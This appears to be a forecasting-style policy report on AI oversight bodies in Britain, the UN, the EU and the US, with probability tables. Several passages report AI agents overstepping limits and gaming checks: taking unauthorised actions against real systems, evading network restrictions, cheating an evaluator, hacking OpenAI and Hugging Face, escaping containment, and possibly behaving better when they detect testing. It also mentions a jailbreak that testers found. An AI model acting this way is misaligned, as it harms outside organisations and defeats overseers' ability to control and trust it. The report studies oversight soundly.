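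The institute has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. The disclosure was also awkward for the institute, because it was running the tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. The institute has also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). A body that published only what companies liked would probably have kept that disagreement private.

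By July the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In early September Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, a problem caused by a government rather than by a company's resentment of criticism. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

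On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

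The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted at least 32 days if it began with Mythos 5.1, and both companies launched models during it.

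The institute's budget, staff and reputation are unlikely to have changed much between August and October, so they don't explain why its access stopped and then resumed. Its resources probably made companies want to cooperate, but gave it no power over a third party that could tell those companies not to.

A British statute would have helped only partly. The Commons committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain. A company that Washington had asked to withhold the model would then have to defy one of the two governments, or it might release the model later in Britain. Even so, a legal duty would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to object to Washington's request, which a voluntary arrangement did not.

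### What the testing has changed

The institute's best-documented effects are on companies' safeguards, as reported by the companies themselves. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that testers from the institute and its American counterpart had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it had redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. OpenAI wrote the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

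Companies like to look cooperative and choose which stories to tell, but both accounts admit specific weaknesses that neither company had to publish. The accounts are at least as good as the evidence that the Cyber Safety Review Board changed Microsoft, because they describe changes to products, while much of what Microsoft offered was promises about management.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A forecaster would also need to know how many the companies fixed, and how soon. The Solarium commission's successor publishes that kind of record for each recommendation. The institute has a good reason not to, because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help attackers, but it could still publish the total number fixed.

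The institute's effect on government decisions is harder to establish. On 29 November 2026 it sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which AI Security Institute (2026) lists as published the next day. Burnham quoted from it before a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also wrote that it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham called for an international agreement on AI at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

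The letter probably strengthened an announcement that Burnham's office was already preparing. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and had already said that AI would be central to Britain's G20 plans. Without the institute, though, the prime minister would have had to rely more on the companies to tell him about the risks.

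### Whether a body can oversee those who must consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call the institute "highly effective", make a good case that expertise can bring influence. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. A regulator that could punish companies might learn less from them, because their lawyers would want to check every answer. British inquiries with compulsory powers have taken about twice as long as those without, partly for similar reasons.

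The opposing view is that testing by consent isn't oversight, because an overseer must be able to do things the company doesn't want. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what the overseen party does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The institute doesn't fully meet any of them, because it can observe a model only while the company allows it, can ask for a justification but not insist on one, and can't impose consequences.

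Rost also argues that disclosure stops being an adequate remedy once models can detect a test and change their behaviour. The institute's disagreement with Anthropic stems from that possibility, and a legal right of access wouldn't resolve it. The institute would need better tests to do so, and these depend on skilled staff, so funding matters more here than legal powers.

The institute's record so far doesn't show which of the two views is right, because most of the documented successes involve companies that were willing to fix what it found. A harder test would be a model that the institute considered too dangerous and the company wanted to release anyway. Other countries provide little further evidence. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies could act on what they discovered. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally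 requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a middle course in which the institute could help set testing standards for AI that the government buys or critical infrastructure uses, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that do the testing. Companies that wanted those customers would then have to meet the standards, and no new power to compel them would be needed. The institute would need a wider mandate, however, and the standards would have little effect on a company that could do without British public contracts.

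### Where a UK AI bill stands

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI, although Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September 2026. On 18 November, the Commons business committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. The committee's Labour majority makes its report harder for a Labour government to dismiss. By convention the government should reply by mid-January 2027.

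In his statement of 30 November, Burnham instead set out principles on human control, transparency, independent verification and spreading the benefits of AI, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and questioned Burnham that day, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that his committee's report had contained many of these principles. Both lists include independent verification, but only the committee's includes a legal power to demand access. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. The G20 leaders don't meet until November 2027, so a government that waited for them could hardly pass a law that year.

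### Two forecasts

The probabilities in the table are original estimates made on 5 December 2026, and no source gives them.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | Resolution criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The institute gains a statutory footing | 9% | 31 December 2027 | An Act with Royal Assent establishes the institute in law, or lets it, a minister or a regulator require developers to provide models for testing |
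| The institute keeps its access before release | 79% | 30 June 2027 | A company document, an institute publication or an on-the-record statement, issued by 31 July 2027, confirms that the institute had at least one new OpenAI model and one new Anthropic model before their public release between 1 January and 30 June |

For the first forecast, a 20 per cent chance that the government introduces a suitable bill by the summer of 2027 seems reasonable, given Burnham's preference for an international agreement. Such a bill might have a 30 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of that year, since even the Hillsborough Law, which had a long campaign behind it, was still in Parliament in September 2026. Multiplying the two chances gives 6 per cent. Another three points, for an amendment to a different bill or emergency legislation after a serious incident, bring the forecast to 9 per cent.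 If the government accepts the committee's recommendation on model access in January, the forecast should rise to perhaps 20 per cent.

The second forecast depends mostly on the US government. Its probability of 79 per cent is the product of three estimates: a 90 per cent chance that the government allows access for at least part of the six months, a 95 per cent chance that both companies then provide it, and a 92 per cent chance that somebody confirms this publicly. The first estimate is high because the administration reversed its previous request within weeks, and because a short interruption wouldn't make the forecast wrong. Uninterrupted access is considerably less likely, since the official who defended the September request described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

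## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UK AI Security Institute can test AI models, but no legislation established it. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. All 193 member states have a vote in the Assembly, so no single government can close the panel. But the panel has no power to test models or make anyone answer its questions. It also may not tell governments what to do, so it will never have an adoption rate, and a forecaster needs another way to judge whether it matters.

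### What resolution 79/325 provides

The terms in the table come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that serves as the panel's charter.

| Feature | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolution; the Assembly may decide on the panel's continuation during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 |
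| Timeline | One report a year; members serve three years |
| Budget | No sum; voluntary contributions, with donors made public |
| Staff | UN support "within existing resources and mandates" |
| Information rights | None; the panel may consult outside experts informally |
| Membership | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation, no UN employees |
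| Reporting duties | An annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", optional briefs, and up to two updates a year to the Assembly |

The panel's strongest feature is its duty to present each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The same resolution created this yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. A known date and audience should help, as the annual defence bill helped the two American technology commissions. But the dialogue lasts two days at most, and all it regularly produces is a summary by its two co-chairs. Nobody has to reply to the panel, and unlike the European Union's scientific panel, it has no regulator to advise.

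The panel has modest funding and staff. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. It also lists 21 people who supported the work. Nine were rapporteurs from UN bodies, and only three helped with editing and drafting. To protect the panel's independence, those three answered to it on matters of substance.

The secretary-general picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed them. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, as Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before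 joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

The panel's lack of information rights matters even though its job is to synthesise existing research. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, even though the panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel can't demand better evidence, so it can only explain how it corrects for the bias.

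The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's scope, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks. The resolution contains almost nothing on procedure. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, which left 40 scientists and other experts to write their own rules while writing their first report.

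### How states voted

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have objected, as it did at the same meeting to a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It called for a vote on that text and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

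The United States did object less than six months later, when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Inquirer reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

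The vote of 117 to 2 is a good sign for the panel's survival, since the United States, one of the two countries that voted no, has no veto in the Assembly. The vote is a much poorer guide to the panel's influence, because the United States has more control over AI than any other government. According to the panel, the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

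### The High-level Advisory Body's seven proposals

The idea for the panel came from an earlier UN commission, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The secretary-general, António Guterres, convened it in October 2023 for 12 months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to its UN web page. It was an agenda commission, and Guterres had little control over the member states that would have to act on its advice.

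Its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven proposals:

- a scientific panel
- a policy dialogue
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for building countries' capacity
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for AI data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

Governments created the panel and the dialogue within a year. The Advisory Body wanted a small secretariat for the panel, according to a United Nations press release, but the resolution provided only support from existing resources.

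Two more proposals survived in a weaker form. The standards exchange is a database that gives access to more than 700 standards and technical reports, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The database helps people find standards, but it doesn't by itself settle conflicts between them. Instead of creating the global fund, member states asked the secretary-general to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", as the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows. They made this request in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted in September 2024.

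The last three proposals are harder to score. The closest match to the proposed AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI and coordinates the panel's secretariat. The capacity network and the data framework don't clearly correspond to any single later decision. Counting the panel and the dialogue as full adoptions gives 2 of 7, or 29 per cent. Adding the database and the financing request gives 57 per cent, and including the office would raise that to 71. Tama's agenda commissions scored 31 per cent on the first measure and 48 on the second, so the Advisory Body did about as well as an ordinary American panel, or slightly better. With only seven proposals, changing one judgement moves the rate by 14 points.

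It is also unclear how much of this the final report caused. It appeared in the same month as the Compact, too late to have shaped much of a negotiation among 193 governments. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) credits the recommendations with inspiring the member states that adopted the Compact, but any such influence must have come mostly through the Advisory Body's interim report and consultations. Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights and technology group, warned at the time against creating another initiative with too little support to have much effect.

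### From the first meeting to the Hugging Face brief

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings.

That is very fast for 40 people on a subject this wide, and the speed has drawbacks. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Its most useful idea for governments is probably the "evidence dilemma", which is that they need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The panel also admits that evidence on whether existing governance instruments work "remains thin". But it presents all this as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues object that the report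 plays down disagreement, which the panel's mandate also requires it to document. They also couldn't tell why the report gave so much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk. Without knowing where the members disagreed, readers can't tell how firmly the panel holds its main conclusions.

The first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July, so delegations had five days to read the report. Few governments can change a negotiating position in that time. In any case, under the resolution the Geneva co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, could only summarise the discussion. Under the charter, delegations will not attempt an agreed text until the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

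The second publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more pointed. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that took place between May and July. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

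The panel took about two months, far less than the Cyber Safety Review Board needed for its Microsoft report. The comparison favors the panel, because the board gathered its own evidence, while the panel worked from disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the evaluator METR and published research. The panel interpreted known facts and did not find new ones. Its interpretation may still be useful, because the conclusions of experts from every region are harder to dismiss as the view of one country or company.

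The brief also comes close to making recommendations. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers and offers these methods as options. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu went further and said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A reader could fairly take that as a recommendation, but it is far too general to score.

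### Whether governments have used the work

There is little public evidence so far that any government has based a decision or a negotiating position on the panel's work. The panel timed its September brief for the week when world leaders gather in New York, and the brief did get attention. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) relayed the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". Such coverage doesn't show that governments used the brief, but officials may have used it without citing it, and less than three months have passed since it came out.

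Governments with their own AI institutes have less need of a UN panel. When Andy Burnham called in November for an international agreement on AI, for example, he quoted an expert letter from Britain's own AI Security Institute. According to the preliminary report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries have the most to gain from the panel but the least influence over the companies that build the models. The panel is therefore best placed to matter by improving understanding.

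### Whether governments should approve the text

The UN's AI panel differs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the obvious model for a UN scientific body, in who approves its text. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line before publication. The AI panel's resolution includes no such step, and according to the panel's FAQ, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

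Government approval has an advantage, because a delegation that has accepted a sentence about the evidence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in a later negotiation. Oweke argues that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments risk producing findings that policymakers ignore. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and richer countries firmly opposed it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a stronger mechanism to encourage "political buy-in", an advisory council that would approve the final report and could change its wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment.

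One argument against approval is that AI changes too quickly for it. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, and Oweke writes that its approval sessions have become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. Approval would also give governments a chance to soften findings they dislike, which Tucker and colleagues call the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Under the IPCC's procedure, for example, the United States, which had objected to the panel's existence, would have helped to settle the wording of the September brief on a failure at an American company.

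On balance the panel is probably better off without government approval, at least for its briefs. But government approval is not the only threat to its independence. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding in place of national donations. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism isn't hostility to the idea. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). A government that dislikes a finding can now cite those conflicts as a reason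 to ignore it.

### Two forecasts

Both probabilities are again original estimates, made on 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | Resolution criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A negotiated text uses one of the panel's findings | 32% | 31 December 2027 | A text that UN member states adopt or agree after 5 December 2026 attributes to the panel, or to one of its publications, a statement about AI's capabilities, benefits or risks. Welcoming or taking note of a report doesn't count |
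| The General Assembly renews the panel | 79% | 30 September 2028 | A resolution, decision or outcome document that the Assembly adopts after 5 December 2026 provides for the panel to continue, with or without changes to its terms |

The first criterion excludes polite mentions because UN resolutions are full of them. A forecast that some text will "take note" of the panel's report would almost certainly come true and show very little.

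There is about a 90 per cent chance that member states agree on at least one suitable text in time. The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue to hold consultations on "common understandings" about AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The dialogue is in May 2027 and the review is due in the Assembly session that opens that September, although the panel's FAQ describes them as coinciding. Negotiators therefore have two separate occasions to agree on a text, besides the Assembly's ordinary resolutions.

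The chance that one of these texts then relies on a finding is perhaps 35 per cent, which makes the combined probability 31.5 per cent. Negotiators can avoid an argument by welcoming the report without repeating its content, especially as no government has approved the wording. But the panel's findings on how unevenly computing power and expertise are spread support what developing countries already ask for, so their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77, has a reason to quote them.

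For the second forecast, there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the Assembly decides on the panel's future by the end of the session, and a 93 per cent chance that it then renews the mandate. The second number is based on the vote in February. The first is lower because the resolution provides only that the Assembly "may" consider the matter, and the members' terms run until February 2029, so delegates could postpone the decision. The forecast would then fail even though the panel was still working.

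A deadlocked review could make both forecasts fail, so they are not fully independent tests. The first forecast should be revised soonest. Its probability should fall to about 20 per cent if states agree on common understandings in mid-2027 without using the panel's findings.

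## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

Unlike the UN panel, the European Union's scientific panel advises a regulator that can fine AI companies. If a majority of the panel's members suspect that an AI model puts the EU at risk, they can send the regulator a formal warning called a qualified alert. The regulator then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it doesn't have to explain a decision to do nothing. No alert had become public by 5 December 2026.

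The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. These powers include fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

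### The charter

The panel's charter consists of two laws. The AI Act required the Commission to set up the panel and lists its tasks in *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Besides raising alerts, the panel advises on which models carry systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), helps develop tests, and supports national authorities that ask for help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedures. Only a new EU law could remove the panel from the Act, so its legal basis is much safer than that of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

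On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 members, the most the regulation allows, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of associated countries such as Norway, and no country may have more than three. The Commission's list has 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the limit. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

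The independence rules are stricter than the UN panel's. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may not take instructions from anyone, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest.

The panel's funding and staff are less independent. Its secretariat comes from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, so the office that receives the panel's alerts also helps to run the panel. The secretariat checks members for conflicts of interest, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. Members are paid only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is therefore unpaid, although alerts are the panel's most distinctive power.

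Neither law sets a date for a report. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but no rule expressly requires it to publish alerts.

### How a qualified alert works

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without the Commission's permission.
2. They need "reason to suspect" one of two things, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. Either a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
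3. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons for concern.
4. At least a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 of the 60 members.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to take any measures. The two weeks don't start until the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
6. If the office wants to act, it informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and then uses its powers. Otherwise it closes the alert.

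"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which is sensible because the panel can't search a company's records. The majority is harder to reach because it must be a majority of all members, not just those who vote. The panel's own rules could make this easier, since the regulation allows a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

The panel can issue an alert about systemic risk without an emergency. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can then designate the model, which obliges the company to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Such an alert could be useful against a company that hasn't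 admitted how capable its model is.

The AI Office's duty to respond requires it only to decide whether to act. The deadline is shorter than the 56 days allowed for replies to British coroners, but the duty is weaker because the office need not explain a decision to do nothing. The lack of such a requirement looks either deliberate or careless, because the same regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information.

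The Act's preamble describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. A forecaster should rely on Article 90 because it is the binding text.

### What the panel can do and what it can only prompt

| Action | The panel's part | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise an alert | Prepares it and votes | The panel |
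| Hold a hearing | Three members ask for one | The chair, who may have the secretariat organise it |
| Demand information from a company | 20 members authorise a request | The Commission, on the AI Office's advice |
| Evaluate a model | Can raise an alert; members may serve as evaluators | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
| Require safeguards or withdraw a model | Three members advise if an alert has led to action | The Commission |
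| Fine a company | None | The Commission |

The panel's access to information is therefore indirect. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand documents that the panel needs for its work, and can fine a company for a misleading answer. But only the member leading the task and those contributing to it, usually three people in total, may see what the company sends. If they found something alarming, they would have to persuade 28 or more colleagues who hadn't seen the documents to vote for an alert.

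An evaluation goes deeper than a request for documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks "in particular following a qualified alert", so the office can also do this without an alert. The Commission can request access to the model and even its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The same article lets the Commission restrict or recall a model.

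Legally, an alert is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these measures, and its only certain effect is that the AI Office must make a decision.

### A late start

The alert was supposed to matter most before the AI Office had its full powers. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 to August 2026, when the rules for general-purpose models applied but most of the enforcement powers did not. Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission appointed no one until June 2026, so the panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

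The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The amendment seems to have left the alert unchanged. The Commission's updated texts of Articles 91 to 93 show no changes to the powers that can follow an alert. The changes concerning the panel's experts affect national governments. According to the legislative tracker BILL, governments will pay for experts at rates equivalent to the Commission's and will lose a route for consulting them directly.

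The indirect effect may be larger. The amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over some AI systems from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission had estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 more full-time staff for this, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the organisation, according to a Council of the European Union document. If the other 38 are slow to arrive, the office will have less time for the panel's warnings.

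The panel's main work so far concerns the incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. On 9 October it held a special meeting about them with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

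The members first met in person on 23 November in Brussels, where they discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission mentioned no alert or formal opinion in its account of the meeting. The panel was still choosing its subjects almost six months after its appointment, while the UN panel had published a brief on the Hugging Face incident in September.

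### How much the alert adds

The alert gives the panel two advantages over an ordinary advisory group. Members can choose the subject, so the Commission can't keep a danger off the agenda by not asking about it. And an alert goes to an office that has a deadline and the power to investigate, while most of the commissions in Tama's studies had to find a legislator or official willing to read their report. The power to fine also gives companies a reason to take the panel's concerns seriously before a vote.

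The panel may be weak. The Commission selects its members, decides whether to renew them and appoints them to paid tasks, so they have some reason to avoid embarrassing it. They also have other jobs. Their best hope of thorough follow-up is the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that in November the office was still looking for outside advice on embedded evaluations of the riskiest models.

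The law may not cover the most worrying cases either. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape while a company is still testing them. If it doesn't, the Commission might be unable to act on an alert about such a model even if it wanted to.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence both for and against the panel's importance. Within months of its appointment, the panel influenced what a regulator asked two leading AI companies, which is more than most advisory groups achieve. But it did so through ordinary advice, and the Commission made the requests without a publicly known alert. While the panel and the Commission agree, the panel gains little from voting formally on an alert. An alert is most useful if they disagree, because closing it would be awkward for the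 Commission if the public found out.

There may be disagreement over what happens after the companies reply. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations. If the replies were unconvincing, an alert would be a natural way for the panel to press for an evaluation.

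### Two forecasts

These probabilities are original estimates as of 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | Resolution criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An alert becomes public | 26% | 31 December 2027 | The Commission, a panel member speaking on the record or a news organisation reports by this date that the panel has issued at least one qualified alert under Article 90 |
| The Commission acts on an alert, if one becomes public | 64% | 31 March 2028 | The Commission or a news organisation reports that, in response to such an alert, the Commission requested information, began an evaluation, requested measures or designated a model as having systemic risk. Void if the first forecast fails |

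The first forecast combines a 35 per cent chance that the panel issues an alert with a 75 per cent chance that the public then learns of it. There is no record of past alerts to provide a base rate. The panel raised no known alert over the Hugging Face break-in, which was about as good an occasion as it could expect, and members have an easier way to influence the AI Office. But AI companies will probably have more incidents in 2027, and an alert about a model's classification wouldn't require an incident. The rules don't require alerts to be published, but 60 experts would know about the vote, and the AI Board would hear of any measures that followed.

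The second forecast is the product of a 75 per cent chance that the Commission uses one of its powers and an 85 per cent chance that a public report links that use to the alert. Sending a company questions takes little effort, and the Commission would find it hard to defend doing nothing after a majority of its own experts had raised an alert. The main risk to the forecast is that the Commission closes the alert because it is already investigating the same matter. The chance that both forecasts come true is about 17 per cent.

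The companies' replies are the next thing to watch. If the AI Office begins evaluating a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without an alert, the first forecast should fall to about 20 per cent, because the panel would have less need to raise one. If the Commission drops the matter and panel members object publicly, the forecast should rise to about 40 per cent.

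## The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Its leaders run government agencies, so they can often act on their own advice, whereas the EU's scientific panel has to persuade a regulator to act. Within two months, the task force had agreed dates with six AI companies for safety measures they had promised in September. But it has no statute behind it, its leaders all work for the president, and it has announced no penalty for a company that misses a date.

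The name follows an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence.

### The charter and its authors

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) had quoted a sentence from the charter eleven days earlier, so somebody in the administration must have drafted it before the members met. Under that sentence, the group is to plan how government should respond to dangers that AI creates for society, but also guard against "overregulation" and against companies gaining control of their regulators. The other terms in the table come from news reports and officials' statements, and the charter may contain more.

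| Feature | Reported terms |
| --- | --- |
| Legal basis | The president's decision, which he announced on social media; no statute |
| Timeline | A report within 120 days |
| Budget and staff | Not reported |
| Information rights | A planned system for companies to report incidents; no reported power to compel them |
| Membership | A chair and three vice-chairs, all senior officials, plus cabinet members and outside advisers |
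| Reporting duties | The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; no reported duty to publish |

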